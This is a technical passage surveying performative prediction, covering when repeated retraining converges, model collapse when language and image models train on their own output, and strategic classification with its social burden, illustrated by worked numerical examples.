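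They proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and the best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. The result holds even for a very simple loop, with squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

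How far ρ must exceed 1 before hard cases appear depends on the precision required. In the construction by Anagnostides and colleagues, ρ exceeds 1 by at most about 68 times the permitted error, so for an error of 0.001 the hard cases already occur at ρ = 1.07. Efficient methods still exist in a much narrower band just above 1, including one of theirs that works where plain retraining has no guarantee. They also proved a lower bound that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about computation. If the only way to get information about the loop is to choose a model and observe what retraining returns, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

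These are worst-case results, and the hard instances come from encoding other difficult problems as loops. They rule out a general method for strong feedback but don't show that a typical strong loop is intractable. Hardt, for instance, found that retraining can converge under strong feedback if part of the training target doesn't depend on the deployed model.

### Neural networks, and data from earlier rounds

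The original theorem measures change in a model's parameters. This suits neural networks badly because two networks can have very different parameters and make the same predictions, and borrowers respond to the predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured sensitivity by how much the data change when the predictions change. This also avoids the convexity problem, because squared error is strongly convex in a network's predictions, though not convex in its parameters.

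Their version of ρ is √(Cε)·M/γ, where γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the predictions, M is its steepest slope, and C accounts for the difference between measuring predictions on the original data and on the data after deployment. If ρ is below 1 and any weighted average of two permitted prediction functions is also permitted, retraining converges to unique predictions. Networks of a fixed size generally lack that averaging property. For these networks, with squared error, the theorem guarantees only that retraining ends up near the stable predictor, provided 2ρ is below 1. The distance depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictions.

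The result of Mofakhami and colleagues requires a stricter way of comparing datasets, the χ² divergence. It compares the probability of each possible data point under the two models and becomes infinite if one model brings about data that the other never would. The Wasserstein distance is not enough, because they found a case in which retraining alternates between two models forever, however low the sensitivity measured with that distance.

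Their experiment shows how restrictive the conditions are. A simulated bank uses a small two-layer network to predict default, and rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction plus a baseline rate. Rejected applicants change the features that are easy to change and apply again. Retraining converged at baseline rates of 70% and 90%, as the theory predicts. But for networks, the theory guarantees convergence only if the baseline is above about 67%, which means the bank rejects about two-thirds of applicants or more whatever the model predicts. Feedback is weak at such high baselines because the model has little effect on who reapplies.

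Another way to help repeated retraining converge is to train on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. Khorsandi and colleagues sharpened the theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues by removing the constant C, and also studied retraining on combinations of past datasets. Under closely related assumptions, averaging the last two datasets raises the threshold for guaranteed convergence from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. They also proved convergence for averages of more than two datasets, but averaging two gave the best threshold.

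A simpler model than theirs shows why old data can help. Suppose the outcome is 1 − 1.1θ, where θ is the forecast, so a higher forecast lowers the outcome. If the developer starts at θ = 0 and retrains on only the latest data with squared error, the forecasts are 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.22 and so on, swinging ever more widely around the stable forecast of 0.476. If the developer instead averages the last two datasets from the second retraining onwards, the forecasts are 1, 0.45, 0.20, 0.64, 0.54 and gradually settle, because successive errors tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. If the outcome is 1 + 1.1θ, the errors all have the same sign, and the same averaging doesn't stop the forecasts from growing without limit. Self-training probably resembles this second case more often, since training a model on its own output tends to reinforce its habits.

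Other extensions change the source of the data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let each round's distribution keep a share of the previous round's, which is closer to a developer who adds new data to an old collection. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), Lee and Zrnic mix in data that the model cannot affect. As Farina and Perdomo describe the set-up, the data in round t follow

(1 − αₜ)D(θₜ) + αₜPₜ,

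where Pₜ is the outside source and αₜ is its share. If half the data come from outside, a change in the model moves the whole dataset only half as far, so the sensitivity halves too. The outside source may itself change from round to round, in which case the model has to follow it and may never come to rest. Both extensions still assume a well-behaved loss and a response without jumps.

### Random mixtures of past models

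Farina and Perdomo avoid these conditions by giving up on a single stable model. The developer keeps the models θ₁ to θ_T from all T rounds and picks one at random each time the system makes a prediction. The mixture is δ-stable if no single model would have had an average loss more than δ lower on the data that the mixture brings about. In symbols, with z drawn from D(θₜ) and both averages running over the T rounds,

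average of E[ℓ(z; θₜ)] ≤ min over θ′ of the average of E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + δ.

Regret(T) is the total loss of the deployed models over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. The theorem is that, for every distribution map, the mixture of models from any no-regret algorithm is Regret(T)/T-stable on average over the samples.

The proof is short because regret and instability are almost the same quantity. Regret compares the deployed models with a fixed alternative on the observed data points, while instability compares them on the full distributions those points were drawn from. The difference is sampling noise, which averages to zero. The argument works for any population because the guarantees of no-regret algorithms hold even against an adversary who sees the current model before choosing the data, and people reacting to a published forecast can do no worse than such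 an adversary.

Retraining on all the data so far is one such algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the problem where plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1, the forecasts become 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. The general bound for this method is (ln T + 1)/T here, so no fixed forecast can beat the mixture by more than 0.056 after 100 rounds, or by more than 0.008 after 1,000. The mixture also approaches the optimal loss in this example, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that in general.

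Such jumps are common outside toy problems. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that graduation rates change abruptly at the cut-off. Their method also works when the data depend on the entire history of deployed models. In that case, it guarantees that no fixed model would have done noticeably better over the sequence of datasets that occurred.

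The drawback is that many models must be deployed. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but manage only a few dozen deployments a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) ask how many deployments are necessary. Their method deploys a model and uses the resulting data to estimate the gradient of the loss. The gradient splits the remaining range of parameters in two, and the method discards the side on which the loss rises. It then deploys a model from the remaining side and repeats the process. When almost none of the range remains, it calculates offline how often to use each deployed model.

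For a convex loss, this takes roughly d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the precision. Making the result ten times more precise adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas the earlier approach would need at least about ten times as many. At high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case. The paper also shows that if the original theorem's conditions hold with ρ at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture and deploy the result as a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining may not converge.

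### What carries over to AI loops

Large networks violate the first condition. Swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the best fit is almost never unique and the loss cannot be strongly convex in the parameters. Measuring sensitivity on predictions avoids this problem, but Mofakhami and colleagues still assume that each round finds the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model. Their χ² condition is also fragile in a self-improvement loop, because an agent that learns to use a new tool will start to produce records that no earlier version could have produced.

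Mixtures don't guarantee stability in general either, because the algorithms behind them rely on convex losses. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo prove that with a non-convex loss even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Their example uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², where z is the outcome and θ is a forecast between 0 and 1, so forecasts are rewarded for being far from the outcome. If the outcome always equals the forecast, every model has a loss of 1 on its own data. Whatever mixture the developer chooses, switching to at least one of 0 or 1 would lower the loss on that mixture's data by at least a quarter. This loss is contrived, and the losses that train real networks may behave better, but nobody has yet proved that they do.

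A method that needs d·log(1/δ) deployments is practical for a credit score with ten features but not for a network with billions of parameters. A developer who wants the guarantees could freeze most of the network and retrain only a final linear layer, with a penalty on its weights. This makes the usual losses strongly convex and d much smaller, but it also limits how much the system can improve, which may defeat the purpose of the loop.

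Accept-or-reject gates create a separate problem, because a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the training data. Suppose a loop trains on every answer that its grader scores at 0.8 or above, and a large group of similar answers scores 0.799. An update that raises those scores to 0.801 adds the whole group to the next training set. The coding agent has the same kind of gate, since one failed test is enough to reject an edit. The convergence theorems that require bounded sensitivity don't apply to such loops.

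This is easier to fix than non-convexity. The developer could keep answers with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.75 to 1 at a score of 0.85. The same nudge would then change the group's acceptance rate from 49% to 51%. The smoother response would lower data quality, because the loop would keep some answers it now rejects and lose some it now keeps.

The stability guarantee covers an equal mixture of the saved versions, whereas developers normally release only the latest one. Deploying the mixture would mean using the first version as often as the newest, which few companies would accept for their customers. It is more realistic inside a self-improvement loop, where "deployment" may only mean generating training data, and a developer can generate data from randomly chosen saved versions without any customer seeing them. If the developer then released only the newest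 version, the guarantee would not cover it.

Keeping old data is already common practice, but it can make updates shrink even if the loop is not settling, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the growing collection. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 1.5θ, where θ is the forecast, and the developer starts with θ at 0 and refits it to all past outcomes each round. The first update is 1. By round 100 the updates are down to about 0.11, but the forecast has reached about 21, the outcome is about 32, and both will keep rising without limit. (The no-regret guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes a bounded range of parameters.) Fitting a model to the latest round's data alone would reveal the problem immediately, since the best fit would be about 32, well above the forecast of 21.

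A developer can also estimate the strength of the feedback directly. Because the theorem concerns how much closer one round of retraining brings two models, the developer can start with two different models, retrain each for one round, and compare their answers on a fixed set of prompts before and after. If they disagreed on 10% of the prompts before the round and 6% after it, the ratio is 0.6, and a few more rounds would show whether it stays at that level. Evidence from one pair is weaker than the theorem's condition, which requires the bound for every pair of models, and disagreement on prompts only roughly approximates the distances in the proofs. A ratio that stays above 1 would be more conclusive, because it would show that the loop magnifies the differences between its starting points.

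## How much outside signal a loop needs

Plain retraining fails when feedback is strong, and no general method is likely to handle every such case efficiently. To get around this, Hardt assumes that some part of the training target, however small, doesn't depend on the deployed model. If this stable signal exists, retraining with a suitable penalty finds it even when the model's own influence is many times stronger, although retraining may recover less than a developer hoped for.

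### A weak signal against strong feedback

Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It gives the best places to the videos with the highest predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. Let f*(x) be the quality of video x, which is the stable signal, and let f(x) be its predicted watch time. Both are relative to an average video, so they can be negative. Once f is in use, the average watch time is

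αf*(x) + βf(x),

where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. The site retrains on squared error plus a penalty, δf(x)², on large predictions. Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty controls feedback. If people watch a video for m on average, the best prediction for it is m/(1 + δ), so each round of retraining gives

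fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

In this affine recursion, each new prediction is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of the last one. Its fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance from that point by β/(1 + δ). With positive feedback, retraining converges whenever δ is greater than β − 1, so a large enough penalty always ensures convergence.

If α is 0.1 and β is 1.5, the feedback is 15 times as strong as the signal. For a video of quality 1 and a first prediction of 0, retraining without a penalty gives predictions of 0.1, 0.25, 0.475, 0.81 and 1.32, which keep growing without limit. Retraining with a penalty (δ = 2) gives 0.033, 0.05 and 0.058, which approach 0.067.

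A second video has quality 0.5, but the first model wrongly favours it, with a prediction of 1. Without a penalty, the second video's lead over the better one grows by nearly half each round. With a penalty of δ = 2, its prediction falls towards 0.033, and the better video overtakes it in the fifth round.

The model may also change which videos people see. This doesn't affect the result, because the best prediction for a given video doesn't depend on how often the video appears. But every kind of video has to keep appearing, because if the site stopped showing one kind, it would have no data to correct its predictions for that kind.

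### The right order but the wrong numbers

At the fixed point, the site predicts 0.067 for the better video, but people watch it for 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.067 = 0.2. With δ = 2, every prediction is a third of the true figure. The predictions are still proportional to quality, so they are good enough for a site that only ranks videos, but not for a bank that sets interest rates from the predicted chance of default and needs accurate values. The earlier example in which a penalty moved the stable forecast from −1 to ½ follows the same formula, with αf* = 1, β = 2 and δ = 3.

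Hardt shows that three consecutive models are enough to recover the scale. Each update is β/(1 + δ) times the one before, so multiplying the ratio of two consecutive updates by 1 + δ gives β. The first three predictions for the better video were 0, 0.0333 and 0.05, so the updates are 0.0333 and 0.0167. Their ratio is 0.5, and β is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The first update also gives αf* = 3 × 0.0333 = 0.1. The developer can then calculate the prediction that would be exactly right once in use, αf*/(1 − β), without waiting for retraining to converge.

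When β is above 1, as it is here, the only accurate predictions rank the videos in the wrong order. In this example they are −0.2 for the better video and −0.1 for the weaker one. If the site used them, watch times would match them, and the weaker video would rank first. Without a penalty, any small error in these predictions would also grow by half each round.

Decoding also needs precise measurements. An error of 0.001 in the third prediction would change the estimate of β from 1.5 to 1.59, and by the sixth round the updates are only about 0.001. If the feedback or the signal changes between rounds, the ratio doesn't isolate β.

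A site that needs only the ranking can use normalization, rescaling the predictions to a standard overall size before each deployment, instead of a penalty. If the signal and the predictions are two arrows with an angle φ between them, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β), which is 0.94 when α = 0.1 and β = 1.5. At that rate, predictions that start out unrelated to the signal, at a right angle to it, are guaranteed to be within 10 degrees of it after 38 rounds. The bound on tan(φ/2) holds for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first predictions point in exactly the opposite direction to the signal.

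### When retraining gets the order wrong

These results assume that feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose a documentary has a signal of 0.6 and a feedback of 0.2, while a prank video has a signal of 0.5 and a feedback of 0.5. The prank's feedback is higher because people tend to watch pranks when they see them at the top of the page. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the documentary and 0.5/0.5 = 1.0 for the prank. It reaches these values from any starting point and the predictions are accurate, but they rank the prank above the documentary, even though the documentary has the higher signal.

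A heavier penalty can correct the order. With δ = 2, the predictions settle at 0.214 and 0.2, and any δ above 1 gives the right order in this example. As the penalty grows, the feedback matters less and the predictions approach a scaled-down copy of the signal. It is hard to know how heavy a penalty to use, but Hardt's decoding works for each video separately, so a developer could at least measure how uneven the feedback is.

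A stable signal can also differ from the one the developer wants. If a misleading thumbnail adds 0.2 to a video's watch time whatever the model predicts, that 0.2 is part of the stable signal. A video whose signal would otherwise be 0.5 will then settle above one with an accurate thumbnail and a signal of 0.6. No amount of retraining or normalization will change this, because the bias comes from outside the loop, which preserves it just as it preserves quality. The site would need other evidence to find the bias, such as viewers' answers when asked whether the video was worth watching.

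### Language models trained partly on their own text

The same idea applies to a language model that trains on a mixture of outside text and its own output. With unlimited data and exact training, the model's probabilities come to match the frequencies in its training set. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest from outside, the gap between the model and the outside text after t rounds is

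Pₜ − P* = λᵗ(P₀ − P*),

where P* stands for the probabilities in the outside text. With λ = 0.9, about 12% of the original gap remains after 20 rounds. Suppose the outside text gives Canberra as the capital of Australia 95% of the time and Sydney otherwise, but the first model answers Canberra only 10% of the time. After 20 rounds it answers Canberra 85% of the time, even though only a tenth of each training set came from outside. In the long run it answers Sydney 5% of the time, because it learns the outside text's errors too.

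The gap can close even if the fresh share falls towards zero, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. Hardt proves that the gap closes if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity (or one round uses only outside text). If the shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, which is about 5% after 20 rounds and keeps shrinking. If they are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the gap never falls below half its original size.

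Developers rarely discard their old data, and keeping it makes this process much slower. If each round adds the same amounts of fresh and generated text to a pool as the last, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−r), where r is the fresh share of the additions. With r = 0.1 and an initial pool the size of one round's additions, about 77% of the gap remains after 20 rounds, compared with 12% if the developer discards the old data. Halving the gap takes about 1,500 rounds if the developer keeps the old data and seven if not. This happens because the pool still contains text from the early, worse models, and each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

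These results describe only how quickly a loop recovers from a bad start. Taken alone, they imply that a developer should discard old data. If the first model matches the outside text exactly, the formula gives a gap of zero in every round, even with no fresh data. In experiments, however, good models that train on their own output get steadily worse.

### How sampling error makes a good model worse

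The formula assumes unlimited samples, but real training sets are finite. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) identifies finite sampling as the main cause of model collapse, the degradation of models that learn from earlier models' output. Rare events disappear first. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data.

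Suppose one medical report in 1,000 mentions a rare condition, and each new training set consists of 1,000 reports written by the previous model. The chance that a given set contains no mention of the condition is about 37%. If that happens, a model that exactly matches its training frequencies will never mention the condition again. If the condition instead appears two or three times by chance, the next model will mention it too often. Averaged over many runs of the loop, the frequency stays at one in 1,000, which is why calculations that assume unlimited data don't reveal the problem. In any single run, though, the frequency drifts until either no report mentions the condition, which happens in 999 runs out of 1,000, or every report does.

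Fresh data stop the drift from building up. With a fresh share of 10%, the long-run variance of a frequency is about five times that of an entirely fresh sample of the same size. This loss of precision doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A condition that has vanished can also come back, since the next batch of outside reports may mention it.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a continuation for every passage, trained the next version on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is 1 if a model gives each correct next word a probability of 100% and 10 if it gives each one a probability of 10%. The first model's perplexity on real articles was 34. With no original data after the first round, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers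 kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

Generating the text with beam search probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities, so unusual wording was less likely to reach the next training set. With a penalty on repetition in the output, later models did even worse.

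According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) compared training image generators on generated images alone, on generated images plus a fixed set of real ones, and on generated images plus new real ones in each round. They concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays degradation.

Bertrand and colleagues proved a more hopeful result. Retraining on a fixed real dataset plus the latest model's output is stable if the first model is good enough and the real share is large enough. If the type of model can represent the data perfectly, the real share is large enough when there is less than half as much generated data as real data. Less capable types of model need more real data. The guarantee covers only loops that start close to the best available model. With finite samples, the model stays within some distance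 of the best one, and that distance shrinks as the number of samples grows.

Their experiments broadly agree with this. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, remained stable on small photographs of objects even with equal amounts of generated and real data. On faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Training on generated images alone failed in both cases. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, but a loop that violates it won't necessarily collapse, as the experiment with photographs of objects shows.

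### Keeping old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that discarding the old data in each round, as most early experiments did, is unrealistic. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, starting each from scratch. In one version, each model's output replaced the previous training set. In another, they added it to the original stories and the output of every earlier model. They added no new real data in either version.

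They also calculated the error for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight line to the previous models' noisy predictions. The table compares the approaches, with the first model's regression error set to 1.

| Training data for each new model | Fourth GPT-2 model's loss on original stories (first model: 1.82) | Tenth regression model's error (first model: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | 2.39 | 10 |
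| Latest model's output, growing amount | 2.18 | 2.93 |
| Original data and all models' output | 1.74 | 1.55 |

The amount of data in the second row grows to match the accumulated pool, so the damage in that row shows that size alone doesn't prevent it. The small improvement in the last row may come partly from the extra training steps that a larger pool allows, so it isn't good evidence that generated stories are useful in themselves.

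The regression result shows why a pool helps. When each round's output replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of noise, so the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a pool, the data from round i make up 1/i of the total, so their noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first round's did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the squared error stays bounded however many rounds are run.

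Keeping old data reduces sampling error but slows recovery from a bad start. For a developer with good original data and an untested loop, sampling error is the greater risk. A developer who suspects that the early models were bad could keep the original data and discard those models' output, if the records distinguish the two.

A bounded error doesn't vanish unless new outside data arrive. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly how much is needed when the data follow a Gaussian distribution. In their model, every round adds a mixture of real and generated samples to a pool, and the developer can't tell them apart. Each round's new real samples make up some share of the whole pool. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if these shares add up to infinity. Hardt found the same condition for accumulated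 text with unlimited data, so at least in this case sampling error doesn't raise the amount of fresh data needed for convergence.

The share of fresh, real data in each batch affects how fast the loop converges. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each new batch is generated, and more slowly if more than half is. Hardt's exponent helps explain this threshold. If the gap left by early errors shrinks as t to the power of −r, where r is the fresh share, its square shrinks as t to the power of −2r. With r = ½ this is 1/t, which is also how fast the squared error of an average falls as real samples accumulate. With a smaller fresh share, the early errors shrink more slowly than this and limit how fast the loop converges.

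Turgeman and Tirer also found that a pool preserves most of the variety even if no fresh data arrive. With 100 real samples at the start, the expected variance stays at or above 98% of its true value no matter how many rounds follow. Without a pool, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the variance shrinks to zero.

### Cases where a pool still collapses

Keeping all the data is guaranteed to prevent collapse only for some kinds of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied pools that start with n real samples and gain n generated ones in each round. They proved that the model stays close to the truth if its probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and a few other standard conditions hold. The required n grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the share of real samples in the pool can shrink towards zero.

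They then constructed models that lack this smoothness and collapse. In the simplest case, the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but puts a tiny probability, about 1/(4n), on values between 2 and 3. When it generates n new samples, at least one lands in that region about one time in five. The model family allows a very narrow spike there, which can give a stray sample a very high probability density. The second model therefore shifts a substantial share of its probability from the true distribution to the spike, even though half its training data are real.

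In that example, the family of models depends on n. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed a single family that eventually collapses at every sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as log log n. They describe both constructions as artificial and doubt that such collapse is possible without abrupt changes in the model. Large neural networks are usually much smoother, and Barzilai and Shamir argue that these networks meet most of the paper's conditions at least approximately. Still, the examples disprove the general claim that a pool is safe whenever the model would learn correctly from real data.

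Image generators can drift for a different reason. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes models that retrain on a mix of fresh and generated samples, and separates several sources of error. It finds that truncating the process that turns noise into images is enough by itself to move the model progressively away from the real data. More samples would not remove this error, because it has the same direction in every round.

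### Text that exaggerates the model's preferences

Sampling temperature is a similar source of systematic error in language models. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word. Lower temperatures favour probable words more, and developers often use them because the text tends to be more reliable. In the experiment on children's stories, lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised the tenth model's loss from 2.91 to 9.85 when output replaced the old data. When output was pooled with the old data instead, the fourth model's loss hardly changed.

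*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) includes temperature in a model of a loop that accumulates human and generated data. Suppose 60% of people's answers are A and 40% are B, and the loop samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds. If 10% of the new data come from people and the rest are generated, a model that starts at 60% for A settles at 96%, while one that starts at 40% settles at 6%. At a temperature of 1, the same 10% would have erased the difference between the two models. If half the new data come from people, both models settle at 75% even at a temperature of 0.5, which is still above the 60% found among people.

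Marchi and colleagues also derive a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees the loop will settle near such a point, allowing for some training error. They argue that earlier work underestimated the need for human data because it used Euclidean distance, which makes distributions over many outcomes look close even when they have nothing in common. With ten equally likely outcomes, a temperature of 1 and no training error, their guarantee requires more than 200 human examples for every generated one, whereas any fixed share of human data would be enough by Hardt's calculation. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it is a poor guide to how much human data a real loop needs.

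### Outside data that are already contaminated

A developer may also overestimate how much of the data really comes from outside. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines groups of models that learn from one another. In one example, three models learn only from each other's output, and a fourth learns from one of them and from natural data. The fourth model also collapses, because one of its sources is unstable. None of the models collapses if natural data reaches all of them, directly or through other models. Another company's model output is therefore a weak substitute for human data unless that model keeps receiving human data itself.

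Even a small amount of bad data can matter if it never goes away. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result known as strong model collapse, in which a share of synthetic data as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the finding that a 10% fresh share is enough, because the two concern different situations. As Barzilai and Shamir explain, the synthetic labels in the strong-collapse result come from a fixed source that differs from the real one, whereas the generated text in a loop improves along with the model. A fixed source of error acts like the misleading thumbnail, and enlarging the dataset doesn't help in this respect if the proportion of errors stays the same.

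### Medical reports written by earlier models

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely a loop's own data can hide this kind of damage. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on real chest X-ray reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those reports and repeated the process for four generations, with 5,000 reports in each. Other runs included a share of real reports in every generation. The table gives the fourth generation's perplexity (lower is better).

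| Real reports in each training set | Perplexity on the model's own reports | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 211.5 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 8.19 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 6.81 |
| 75% | 1.21 | 6.21 |

The original model's perplexity on real reports was about 5.4. All four models look almost perfect on their own reports. The one with the most real data looks slightly worse than the others on this measure, but it is the best of the four on real reports, where the one with no real data is far behind. Perplexity on the loop's own output is therefore close to a pure self-confirming metric here. Elsewhere, the paper gives somewhat different figures of 1.48 to 1.54 for the mixed runs on their own reports, but these don't separate good models from bad ones either.

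Most of the benefit came from the first 25% of real data. The figure of 211.5 is imprecise, with a reported spread of 209, but it is so far above the others that the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The mixed runs didn't return to the original 5.4, although in theory they would have with unlimited data. Some of the remaining difference may be due to having fewer real reports to learn from.

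Generating more reports didn't help. When the number rose to 25,000 by the fourth generation, perplexity on real reports was 346.6. If sampling error were the only problem, more samples should have slowed the collapse, so the models were probably making systematic errors as well. But the results vary too much to tell whether the larger set was worse than the smaller one.

The loss affected medical content as well as wording. In a separate test on 790 general clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222 in those from the fourth generation, and perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787. Fractures, nodules and masses disappeared from the sample of generated X-ray reports that He and colleagues examined.

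Another of their experiments shows that outside data in the inputs is not enough if the targets come from the loop. In every generation, a model that writes reports from images trained on 9,781 real chest X-rays, paired with reports written by the previous generation. Over four generations, the proportion of reports that described nothing wrong despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%. In Hardt's terms, the target contained no stable signal, because the loop had produced every report the model learned to imitate.

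## When the thing being measured adapts to the measure

A video site or a language model can change its own data without anyone trying to raise a score, but people who know how a model judges them have a reason to try. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might count the books in its applicants' homes. Parents might then fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players called Jury and Contestant.

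In this game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, represents everyone being judged and can then change each person's features at a cost. A person's features change if acceptance is worth more than the least costly change that secures it. Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly according to their original features. Acceptance can bring benefits other than a loan or a school place. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because a "high-risk" label brings extra follow-up care.

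### What it costs to raise the bar

Suppose a bank's applicants start with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those who start at 60 or more are creditworthy. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point of score costs c = 0.1, so an applicant will add up to 1/c = 10 points to pass. If the bar is at 60, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and passes, although none of them is creditworthy.

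The bank can restore the selection it wanted by raising the bar by 1/c, to 70. Applicants below 60 would now have to incur a cost of more than 1 to pass, so they stay where they are. But creditworthy applicants between 60 and 70, who used to pass at no cost, now have to incur one. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people must incur to pass it.

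| Bar | Unqualified people who pass, as a share of all applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.031 |
| 70 | 0% | 0.125 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general if looking like a better risk always takes more effort and looking like a worse one takes none. Any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people respond also puts a higher burden on the qualified. They argue that the best choice often lies between the extremes. In the example, a bar of 65 removes half the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden.

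The burden can also fall unequally. If each point costs some applicants 0.2 instead of 0.1, they can raise their scores by only five points, so with the bar at 70, those who score between 60 and 65 fail despite being creditworthy. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Even when they assumed the same cost per point for everyone, raising the bar widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

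### Strategic behaviour as a distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues showed that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Each data point from D(θ) comes from a person with features x and outcome y in the population as it was before any rule existed. That person switches to the features x′ that give them the greatest net benefit under the model θ, so the data point is (x′, y). The performatively optimal model is the best rule Jury could publish, knowing how Contestant will respond.

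In the bank example, θ is the bar and the optimal value is 70, but every bar from 65 to 70 is stable. At a bar of 62, the people who raise their scores to meet it started between 52 and 62, and four-fifths of them are unqualified. A bank that refitted the bar to its records would therefore raise it slightly to exclude them. Once the bar reaches 65, at least half the people scoring exactly at the bar are qualified, so refitting no longer raises it. Refitting doesn't lower it either, because everyone who shows a lower score is unqualified.

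These stable bars are the Nash equilibria of the game. Milli and colleagues proved that, for continuous costs, they form a range with the most accurate bar at the top. They regard the lower burden of the other bars as an argument for choosing one of those instead. Performative risk counts only the bank's errors, so it is lowest at the top bar, which is the worst of the stable bars for qualified applicants.

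With many features, the best rule is harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each set of features has a price, as books do, and switching from one set to another costs only the difference in price. The method accepts anyone whose features meet a cut-off price, which it chooses using labelled examples. A more elaborate rule would do no better, because people could switch for free to any equally expensive features that passed. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the classifier only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

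Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works. Anagnostides and colleagues extended this to local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. No efficient method finds one in every case unless P = PLS, which would mean that every problem in a broad class of local search problems can be solved efficiently. Most researchers doubt that P = PLS.

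### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues used a smoother response in the credit simulation that tested when retraining converges. Suppose a model adds θ to a person's risk score for each unit of some feature. Lowering the feature by d gains the person θd and costs d²/(2ε), so the best choice is d = εθ, which gives

x′ = x − εθ.

With θ = 0.3 and ε = 2, for example, everyone lowers the feature by 0.6, which gains them 0.18 and incurs a penalty of 0.09. A larger ε reduces the penalty for a given change. ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map, since changing θ by one unit moves every person by ε.

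In the simulation, people could change three features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. About 45% of the people in the data had defaulted, and changing their features did not affect these outcomes. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights.

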